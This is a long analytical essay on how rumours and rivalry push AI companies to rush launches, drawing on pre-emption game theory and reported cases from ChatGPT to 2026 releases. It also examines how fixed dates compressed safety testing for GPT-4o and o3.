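So far the rival's chance of launching has stayed at 5% whatever the company does. Suppose instead that the rival follows the same rule as the company and hears false rumours about it 10% of the time. Even when the company is keeping to its plan, the rival now launches in 14.5% of periods, which is 5% for its own reasons plus a tenth of the remaining 95% because of false rumours. Starting from this higher figure, the company should put the chance of a rival launch at 31% after hearing a rumour with 30% false alarms, which it used to ignore. It goes from never rushing to rushing in 37% of periods, only because the rival now reacts to rumours too.

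Economists study this kind of mutual nervousness with games of pre-emption, which means acting early to avoid being second. In these games, waiting improves what a player has to offer, but whoever moves first gets an advantage.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper with time. A firm without a competitor would wait for a good price. With a competitor, each firm can do better by adopting just before the other's planned date, so the planned date moves earlier and earlier. This stops when a firm is indifferent between leading and following, as Steg (2016) explains in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*.

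A made-up example shows where the undercutting stops. Suppose that going first is worth 16 to a company if it launches on the ideal date, that going second is worth 10, and that the leader's payoff falls by 1 for each week it launches early. The companies will undercut each other until the launch is six weeks early. Going first is then also worth only 10, so neither company would launch any earlier. The leader has lost its whole advantage of 6 by launching early, and neither company is better off than if it had agreed to go second.

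Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can instead hold off and adopt late if the gain from pre-empting is small enough. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, notes that this is more likely when a follower would respond without a long delay. That fits AI companies whose customers move their spending to a rival's new model within weeks and later move it back. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, point out that going second can even be better. In their example, the first phone maker to launch may win loyal customers, but the second may sell a better phone that costs less to make. Companies that expect to gain by following have no reason to rush.

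### Rivals who cannot see each other's progress

Frontier developers don't fully know each other's circumstances, so their position is closer to the model in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) than to Fudenberg and Tirole's, where firms do. In the 2011 model, two firms each improve an innovation in random steps that the other can't see. Each pays a running cost to stay in the race and can end it at any time by patenting what it has. The first to patent gets a better payoff than it would have had as the second. Each firm learns only that its rival has not patented yet.

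Each firm then moves as soon as its innovation is good enough, but the standard it sets falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably not achieved much, so there is little danger in waiting for a better result. Later, the rival has had time to make progress in secret, and a firm becomes willing to settle for a weaker innovation rather than risk being second. A rival's silence can therefore become more alarming the longer it lasts. By contrast, when a rival either has a finished model or doesn't, a month without hints is mildly reassuring.

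OpenAI's switch from GPT-4 to an older model looks like this kind of settling for less, but a rumour prompted the switch, and the theoretical model doesn't include rumours.

Hopenhayn and Squintani then let both firms see each other's progress at all times. Under fairly mild conditions, the race ends sooner on average. When a firm sees its rival getting close, it lowers its own standard, and the rival does the same. Their standards drop at once to a level that firms working in secret approach only after a very long time. Visible progress also makes something like a panic possible. If either firm expects the other to move now, its best response is to move now too, so both may move even though each would have preferred to wait.

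Secrecy slows the race because a firm that can't see its rival's progress can't be sure the rival is close. By the same reasoning, leaks speed it up. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest growing industrial espionage as one of several possible reasons American firms began patenting faster in the mid-1980s. Even secretive competitors move too early for their own good. They would wait longer if they were one team sharing the proceeds, at least where each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress.

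These results differ from the worked example, in which very good intelligence reduced haste, because the two concern different kinds of information. The rumours in the example are about schedule, so a company that learns its rival isn't about to launch can relax. The firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model learn about capability, so they know only that the rival could launch soon. Anthropic's chatbot worried OpenAI's executives for the same reason, since they had heard about a capability and had to guess when it would be launched.

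The model is also much simpler than the AI industry. It has two firms and one irreversible move, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and can recover from a bad launch with the next one. The pressure to pre-empt a rival is probably weaker in the industry, because losing one round is less serious.

Doubts about a rival can also encourage patience. Hendricks considers firms that are not sure whether their competitor is an innovator, which might move first, or an imitator, which never moves first but follows as soon as another firm has moved. Even a very small chance of facing an imitator is enough to prevent the full unravelling. If the rival hasn't moved by the date on which an innovator should have, it is probably an imitator, and the firm has no need to hurry. Innovators therefore have a reason to wait, so that their rivals mistake them for imitators. In 2022, Anthropic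 chose to behave like an imitator. It had a product but was waiting for another company to go first. OpenAI either gave little weight to the possibility that Anthropic was waiting or found the risk of being wrong too large.

Some experimental evidence supports this kind of patience. Hendricks cites laboratory experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey with the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to grab a growing pot of money or leave it for the other. Theory predicts that the first player grabs it immediately, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results made sense if players believed there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist who wouldn't grab first. The stakes were far smaller than in a product launch, and executives may be less trusting than experiment volunteers.

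A company may not know whether it has a competitor. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) studies rivals that enter at random, secret times and reveal themselves only by moving. In this model too, private information tends to reduce the losses from rushing. But the pressure to move can rise as well as fall over time, so a company that gets through the first few months can't conclude that the danger has passed.

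### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a company that rushes will launch first. If a rival is three days from launching, the rival will still launch first, and the company has the drawbacks of rushing without the benefit. Strictly, p should be the probability that the rival launches after the hurried date but before the planned one. A rumour of a launch next week may therefore be a weaker reason to rush than a rumour of a launch next month.

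Companies can also check a rumour before acting on it. In the worked example with 10% false alarms, a reliable check after each rumour would be worth up to 1.4 to the company, about 70% of the loss from rushing, because it would prevent most of the pointless launches. But OpenAI had at most a few days to check the rumour if it wanted to launch by the end of the month, and the people who knew the truth worked for the competitor.

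Waiting also lets a company learn more about its own product. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models two players who pay for information about whether a risky move is a good idea. The first to stop investigating and make the move gets a higher payoff, whether or not the move was a good idea, and neither player can see the other's progress. Pre-release safety testing is much the same. A company that stops testing early loses the chance to discover a reason not to launch, so it can't know the full value of c when it decides.

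An executive who wants to launch a product has a reason to repeat an alarming rumour about a rival without checking it closely. OpenAI had other motives to launch ChatGPT in 2022, so this may have happened there. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the rumour changed anyone's mind or settled a decision that was already leaning towards launch.

The loss from being second is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. The highest bet on how many users ChatGPT would gain in its first week was a tenth of the number it reached in five days, so OpenAI's staff can't have expected anything like its actual success when they weighed the risk of losing to Anthropic. The loss looked enormous afterwards. According to Reuters' account in Daily Sabah, Anthropic spent about three years catching up, until an update to its coding tool, Claude Code, shifted the rivalry in its favour in late 2025.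 Google responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red" and speeding up its own products.

Executives knew of that example when they made every later launch decision. If they come to believe that L is 100 instead of 10, while the loss from going early stays at 2, the threshold falls to 2%. The chance that the rival launches in an ordinary period is 5%, already above that threshold, so the company would rush even without a rumour.

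## Later launches reported as responses to rivals

Reporters have described several launches since ChatGPT as responses to a rival, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. The strongest evidence is an admission by the company. Agreement among several insiders who each know about the decision is nearly as strong, and a single anonymous report is much weaker. Often the only evidence is that two launches happened close together, and observers conclude that one caused the other.

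OpenAI hurried in November 2022 because it expected a rival to launch, so a better forecast could have changed its decision. A better forecast would be of little help to a company that hurries because a competitor has already launched.

### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, as Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times in December 2022. Anyone could try ChatGPT, so the managers could see what OpenAI had without guessing. They feared that people would ask a chatbot for information instead of using Google Search. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, the company moved staff from various departments to help develop and release AI products, aiming for a conference expected in May 2023. By January 2023 it planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a version of its search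 engine with chatbot features.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. The announcement came a day before Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing that ran on OpenAI's technology. Google may therefore have been trying to pre-empt Microsoft as well as responding to ChatGPT, but only the timing supports that.

*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as saying at a 2025 conference that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the product "still had a lot of issues at that time". But Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT, a delay that also fits his description of "a few months". There is good evidence that Google reorganised its work because of ChatGPT, but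 much less evidence of how far it moved Bard's launch date.

### OpenAI's "code red" and GPT-5.2

Reports also described OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as rushed, mainly in their safety testing. The next well-documented alarm about a rival came in late 2025, when Google was pulling ahead. Gemini reached 650 million monthly users in October, and Google released Gemini 3 in November to strong benchmark results.

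On 1 December, about two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, Sam Altman sent OpenAI staff a memo declaring a code red of his own. The Information first reported the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) then drew on its own sources, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He also told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents, so Google's launch slowed some of OpenAI's projects even if it sped up others.

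A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was racing to release GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3, according to Keegan's summary in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. Fortune (2025) reported that on 9 December OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised "a really exciting series of things that we release", starting fairly soon. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

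OpenAI denied that the memo had set the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, also reports her saying that the company had been building the model for many months and that people should not see it as a direct response to Gemini 3. Other executives said selected customers had been testing it for several weeks. Kahn points out that, if so, OpenAI must have finished the model before Altman sent the memo.

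Simo was almost certainly right that OpenAI had not built GPT-5.2 in response to the memo, since nobody trains and prepares such a model in ten days. She was probably right about the date too, in a narrow sense. According to Goldman, the memo told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, so executives must have chosen the approximate date by the time Altman sent it. But Gemini 3 had been public for two weeks by then, and they could have brought the launch forward during those weeks. Simo's denial is less convincing on this point, because a company that wants customers to trust a new model has a reason to deny that it hurried.

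*When Speed Beats Perfection* (Garner, 2025) repeats a claim that some employees wanted more time for GPT-5.2 and that OpenAI overruled them. If true, this would be the most important fact about the launch, but it is second-hand, and Garner qualifies it with "reportedly". Simo told reporters that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

### Four companies in 72 hours

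Within 72 hours in early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026). *AI Watch* gives no reason for the timing, and no insider seems to have said that any of the companies changed its date because of the others. OpenAI had paused Astra a month earlier over safety protocols, so at least one of the dates depended partly on something other than rivals.

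Unrelated launches often fall close together. If rivals make n launches a year at random times, the chance that none of them falls within a given window of d days is about e^(−nd/365). With 40 rival launches a year, a company that picks its date without considering rivals has a 10% chance of launching on the same day as one and a 54% chance of launching within three days of one, before or after.

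| Rival launches a year | Chance of one on the same day | Chance of one within three days either side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 32% |
| 40 | 10% | 54% |
| 80 | 20% | 78% |

Nobody seems to publish a yearly count of launches, but 40 is a realistic estimate. OpenAI alone released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna (as a pair) and GPT-6.2 between August 2025 and November 2026. That is seven launches in about 15 months, or between five and six a year, and the list is probably incomplete. Seven rivals launching that often would make about 40 launches a year.

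Launches also cluster more than they would if their dates were random. GPT-5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 all came out on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If every company launched only from Tuesday to Thursday, the chance that a launch shared its day with at least one of 40 rival launches would be 23% instead of 10%. Holidays and conferences affect several companies at once, and governments can too. According to The Information, Altman told staff that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to.

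Four companies launching within 72 hours is rarer than a pair of launches, but how rare depends heavily on what we count. If eight companies each launched at random times and as often as OpenAI, the chance that at least four of them would launch within 72 hours of each other would be about 12% in any one year. If they launched twice as often, which is plausible once we include smaller models like Gemini 3.8 Flash, we should expect such a cluster about once a year. The chance for four specific companies is only 0.2% at the lower rate, but that figure would apply only if these four had been named in advance, and they weren't.

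A genuine response to a rival's launch may come weeks later, as GPT-5.2 came about three weeks after Gemini 3. But with 40 rival launches a year, 92% of all launches have a rival's launch in the preceding 23 days, so someone looking for a launch that could have provoked another will nearly always find one.

### The rumour behind the Navier–Stokes proof

That same week OpenAI acted on a rumour about Anthropic, and this time the company said so itself. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is whether the equations of fluid motion allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that they do.

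OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's researchers heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August and had just seen a jump in its mathematical ability. The work began when the rumours and this jump led them to try the model on every open Millennium problem. Altman wrote that there had been rumours about Anthropic's models and "we were curious if ours could do it too", as quoted in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

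OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on different versions of each problem, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. It also gave them easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. About 100 agents solved the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, took another 17 hours.

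Executives told reporters on a call that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. They also said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, Live Science reported. That matches the price of the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems, at Astra's public rate of $50 per million output tokens. At the same rate, the 130 billion they used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

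#### What the rumour got right and wrong

The rumour grew out of work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked on fluid equations for about a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. In August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations can break down under a smooth external force, and by 22 August they had verified the proof in Lean. Buckmaster described the project as a personal collaboration in which neither employer was officially involved. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's side, says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for the proof.

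The rumour was right that someone at Anthropic had made a major unpublished advance with the help of AI, but wrong about almost everything else. The pair had not solved Navier–Stokes or any other Millennium problem, although they thought they had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects posts in which Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the story. In what he was told was the original version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture true. For Navier–Stokes, that would mean that smooth flows never break down, the opposite of what OpenAI later proved.

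Glazer found that none of the OpenAI employees spreading the rumour could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI. People who hear the same story from two colleagues tend to treat it as confirmed. In the earlier worked example with 10% false alarms, one rumour raised the chance of a rival launch from 5% to about 30%. A second, independent source would raise it to 77%, but if both colleagues heard the rumour from the same person, the estimate should stay at 30%.

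OpenAI had a chance to check the rumour before finishing its own work. On 3 September Buckmaster told a mathematician there that the rumour was probably about him and that he and Alpöge would soon publish work they were confident in, but he didn't say what they had proved. The mathematician replied the same day that details would help the two sides avoid competing, but Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week. OpenAI still believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes when it contacted them on 6 September to offer a joint announcement. It learned only then that they had solved Euler. Buckmaster had good reason to be careful with unpublished work, but his caution left the rumour uncorrected while OpenAI's agents were running.

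#### Who hurried, and what they gave up

No one is known to have solved Navier–Stokes when the rumour reached OpenAI, but OpenAI had solved it by Saturday. The company's main conclusion from the false report was that AI might now be able to solve such problems. This was correct, and its own model's progress already suggested it. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. He suggests that knowing of an unpublished solution might likewise lead others to spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

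The mathematicians also rushed to publish. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had planned to spend more time on a readable account, but felt they had to publish sooner once word of their progress had reached OpenAI. They announced their results shortly before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop". They held back their result on the easier version of Navier–Stokes because Lean had not finished checking it. The pressure led them to compromise on readability, which is a matter of judgement, but they still waited for a pass-or-fail check of the proof.

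OpenAI's conduct after it had the proof does not look much like a race. Altman says the company offered to let the pair publish first, to suggest that they receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes paper. Buckmaster declined the offers. He says Bubeck threatened his career and twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author. Bubeck denies trying to take Alpöge off his own work and has apologised for a remark about Buckmaster's career. TNW notes that no one has independently checked either account of these private conversations.

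It is also unclear how much OpenAI gained from the pair's ideas. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had solved Euler by totally different means. Its Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a similar method to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. This doesn't prove a leak, because both teams relied on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification and attribution, according to *AI Ethics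 Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026).

This was a research effort, not a product launch. OpenAI did not offer the new model to customers or bring forward a release date, and it says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. It could start within a day of hearing the rumour because it only had to redirect existing computers to a model it was already training. A company that hears a similar rumour about a product still has to test its own product and prepare it for customers. That takes longer, so the company has more time to find out that the rumour is false. OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that rumours about rivals influence its decisions, but not much evidence of how often they change a launch date.

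### Anthropic's answer to Astra

By mid-September Anthropic was the company under pressure. Three people told Reuters, in a story The Straits Times carried on 19 September, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra. A week earlier Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic knew what it was competing against, since Astra had been on sale for more than two weeks and spending figures from Ramp and OpenRouter showed customers moving to it. Anthropic was still the larger business, with annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

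One source said that Anthropic was evaluating the next model's safety as part of its deliberations. The company declined to comment. Having three sources strengthens the report, but all three spoke to the same news agency and described a decision that Anthropic had not yet made. The discussions also covered how to balance spending on new models against profits before the company's stock-market listing, so Astra may have been one consideration among several.

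On 22 September, three days after the Reuters story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said that the model matched the performance of its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July. Within hours of Anthropic's release, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models related to Astra. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) called the timing a sign of the companies' heated rivalry but quoted nobody who said that either company had changed its release date.

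Opus 5.5 could have been the model that Reuters' sources had in mind, though they didn't name it. If so, Anthropic had probably finished most of the work before 19 September. The company said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing to date, that outside groups had evaluated it, and that it carried safeguards previously reserved for Fable 5.1. This doesn't suggest a launch prepared in three days, although only Anthropic knows how long it had planned to test. OpenAI had often followed a flagship with cheaper versions, so it was likely to release one around this time anyway.

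Two launches on the same day are better evidence of a response than two in the same week, but they aren't conclusive. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30% chance that one company was responding to the other, and that half of all such responses come on the same day. If unrelated launches fall on the same day 10% of the time, seeing a same-day launch should raise the estimate to about two-thirds. 22 September was a Tuesday, and if companies launch only from Tuesday to Thursday, coincidences are more common and the estimate rises only to about half.

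Prices are easier to change at short notice than models. OpenAI cut the price that developers pay to half of what it was charging for GPT-5.6 in a promotion, which put its price below Anthropic's. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Fortune that the two companies were in a price war, offering cheaper models and cutting the prices of their most expensive ones. If either company reacted to the other that day, it may have changed its prices rather than its launch date.

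### Launches already made and launches expected

Of the seven cases since 2022, only two clearly depended on a belief about something a rival had not yet made public.

| Case | What the company reacted to | Was it public? | Best evidence of a reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Rumour of Anthropic's chatbot | No | Several insiders |
| Google's code red, 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | Press reports and a later remark by the chief executive |
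| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Gemini 3 | Yes | Leaked memo and press reports, with a denial about the date |
| Four launches, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Timing alone |
| Navier–Stokes effort, September 2026 | Rumour of solved problems | No | Company admission |
| Anthropic's next model, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Three anonymous sources, one news agency |
| Launches of 22 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Timing alone |

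In both cases OpenAI was reacting to a rumour that made Anthropic look closer to an announcement than it was. Two cases at one company can't show that developers generally overestimate their rivals. Journalists may also be more likely to investigate a rumour that turned out to be wrong.

Once a rival has launched, a company has to weigh the loss from each further week behind, which it can estimate from its own sales, against the loss from releasing early. Forecasting still matters a little, because a company gains less by rushing to match a rival that will release something better next month. But Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 would probably have been about as alarmed however well they had predicted the rival's launch. An earlier warning might have let them start work sooner and hurry less at the end.

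The published cases probably leave out some launches that successfully pre-empted a rival's. If a company learns that a rival will launch on Thursday and releases its own model on Tuesday, outsiders may well describe the rival as the one responding, because it launched second. Unless someone inside the first company talks, as OpenAI's employees did about ChatGPT, outsiders won't know that the company chose its date based on a forecast about a rival.

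## What earlier launch dates did to safety testing

A company can bring a launch forward without testing less if it starts testing sooner, hires more testers or leaves out features it hasn't checked. People who blame competition for weak testing usually claim that a company fixed its launch date because of a rival, that it tested less as a result, and that people came to harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is the best documented case. There is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the date and compressed some of the testing, weaker evidence that a rival was the reason, and still weaker evidence that the compressed testing caused harm.

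### What a fixed date squeezes

Suppose a company plans 10 days for the first tests, 7 for repairs, 7 for retesting and 4 for writing the safety report. The model arrives 10 days late, but the launch date doesn't change. The company still needs the first tests, because it can't repair faults it doesn't know about. Repairs, retesting and the report now have to fit into 8 days instead of 18.

Earlier launch dates often hurt outside testers most, because they tend to get access near the end. A developer can give them more time by sharing an earlier version, but then they test a model that customers will never use. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed that an early version can behave very differently from the one that replaces it.

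Testers may also run each test fewer times. A model can respond differently to the same request, so a few attempts can miss dangerous behavior. If the behavior occurs in 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Computers can run many attempts at once, but people still have to read the alarming results and decide which are real.

A short test can still be good. Software now does much of the testing that people once did by hand, and a team that has rehearsed can begin as soon as the model arrives. A small update also needs less testing than a new model, provided someone checks that the update is small.

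### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on Monday 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, thought the presentation might have drawn some attention away from Google. Google had tried to do the same to OpenAI by posting a video of Gemini answering questions about a live camera feed some 45 minutes before OpenAI's presentation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder* (2024).

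That July, The Washington Post described the testing behind the launch. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted the year before to guard against catastrophes such as AI-assisted bioweapons. Three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers did the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees.

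A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a milder account. He told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators to be ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, to expect limited time to analyse them.

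OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. Eight days after the launch, OpenAI (2024) had already listed "additional time for safety testing before major launches" among the changes it needed to make.

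These accounts are mostly compatible. OpenAI seems to have run every test it had planned, but with no time to deal with an unexpected result. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because employees expected the model to pass and companies often plan events around products they expect to launch. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more troubling. The fallback plan would have worked only if someone had recognised an alarming result in time.

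The week also covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on successive versions from early March to late June, or from about ten weeks before the launch to about six weeks after it. The final group tested the unreleased voice mode in OpenAI's iPhone app. OpenAI kept its launch date partly by leaving this feature out. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* that the company had put it off until autumn because of continuing safety tests.

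### Whether Google set the date

The Post did not say why OpenAI's leaders chose May. The claim that they were responding to Google comes mainly from people suing the company. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. They say that when Sam Altman learned Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, he moved the launch to the day before and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The complaint gives no source for the original date or for Altman's reasons, and relies on press reports for its account of the week of testing.

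Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into a week, and its *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives a similar account. The complaints draw on the same reporting, so the repetition adds little evidence. The Carrier complaint also says that a tester called the cut in GPT-4o's testing "reckless", but it cites an April 2025 Financial Times article about a different model, o3.

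Sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, also raises doubts about how the company reviewed its models. Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" and sometimes deceiving her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The Carrier complaint adds that she said he had lied to her about a model's safety review, and that former board member Helen Toner testified that he had launched GPT-4 Turbo without review by the Deployment Safety Board. If Murati and Toner are right, a safety review at OpenAI could fail even without a tight deadline, but neither statement explains the timing of GPT-4o's release.

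OpenAI very likely chose the eve of Google's conference deliberately. Google's plans could explain why OpenAI chose that Monday, but not necessarily why it launched in May at all. Bringing a launch forward by a few days to upstage a competitor would take away little testing time. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI brought it forward by several months, which would take away a great deal more, but there is much less evidence for that.

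Even if the lawsuits are right, this decision differed from the one that produced ChatGPT because OpenAI had accurate information about its rival's schedule. The date of Google's conference was public, and anyone could expect Google to present new AI products there. A better forecast would therefore not have given the testers more time.

### Whether the short test caused harm

The Raine family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI "did a week of testing instead of months of testing" to beat Gemini. The family and other plaintiffs argue that this haste contributed to deaths. These are allegations, not findings. But the tests that OpenAI compressed into a week were for catastrophic risks, so more time for them would not obviously have shown how the chatbot would treat a distressed teenager over months of conversation.

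The Raine complaint makes a stronger argument about test design. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single questions, the model got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from tests with several rounds of conversation, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5%. Later that month the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. Another month of single-question tests would not have revealed this weakness. Testers with more time might have tried longer conversations, but nobody can know that. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o several times after its launch, so the later score may not describe the version released in May 2024.

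The chronology in the Carrier complaint supports the same conclusion. It says that ChatGPT kept replying appropriately to Alice Carrier throughout 2024, including the more than seven months after GPT-4o's launch, and it blames later updates for the change. If that is right, the testing of those updates matters more to her case than the hurried week of testing in May.

### Days instead of months for o3

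The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing much further. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and found some worrying abilities only after two months. They had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to launch. One person testing o3 said safety testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

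Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automation had made its testing more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

A rough calculation shows how much would depend on that automation. Suppose that testers working at the pace of GPT-4's testing take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would have a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only an 11% chance within a week. If automation let them do ten times as much each day, the chance of finding it within a week would rise to 69%. But automation mostly speeds up existing tests, so it helps less with finding an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

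Critics also objected to which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test for misuse by fine-tuning models, or training them further on specialised data, to see how dangerous they could become. The Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no rule required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that it later changes. OpenAI said these were almost identical to the final models. That may well be true, but outsiders would have to test both to confirm it.

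METR publicly gave a similar account of its own work. It said that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple supporting software, and that the model would probably score higher with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Such a short test is likely to make a model look less capable than it is, and underestimating dangerous abilities is riskier than overestimating them.

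Comparing o3 with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the trend, because GPT-4's six months of testing may have been unusually long. Still, eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and METR's statement supports their main point.

The testers blamed competition, but not a particular launch. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* named Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of, while TechBriefly stressed DeepSeek. This suggests that OpenAI routinely hurried. If so, correcting one false rumour would do little to slow it down. The second-hand claim that OpenAI overruled staff who wanted more time for GPT-5.2 would fit this pattern.

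### Late and missing safety reports

A company can easily postpone a safety report, because the product works without it. OpenAI dated its GPT-4o system card 8 August 2024, 87 days after the model's launch. METR dates its own assessment of the model to 7 August.

In 2025 several companies released models before publishing a full report, or without publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

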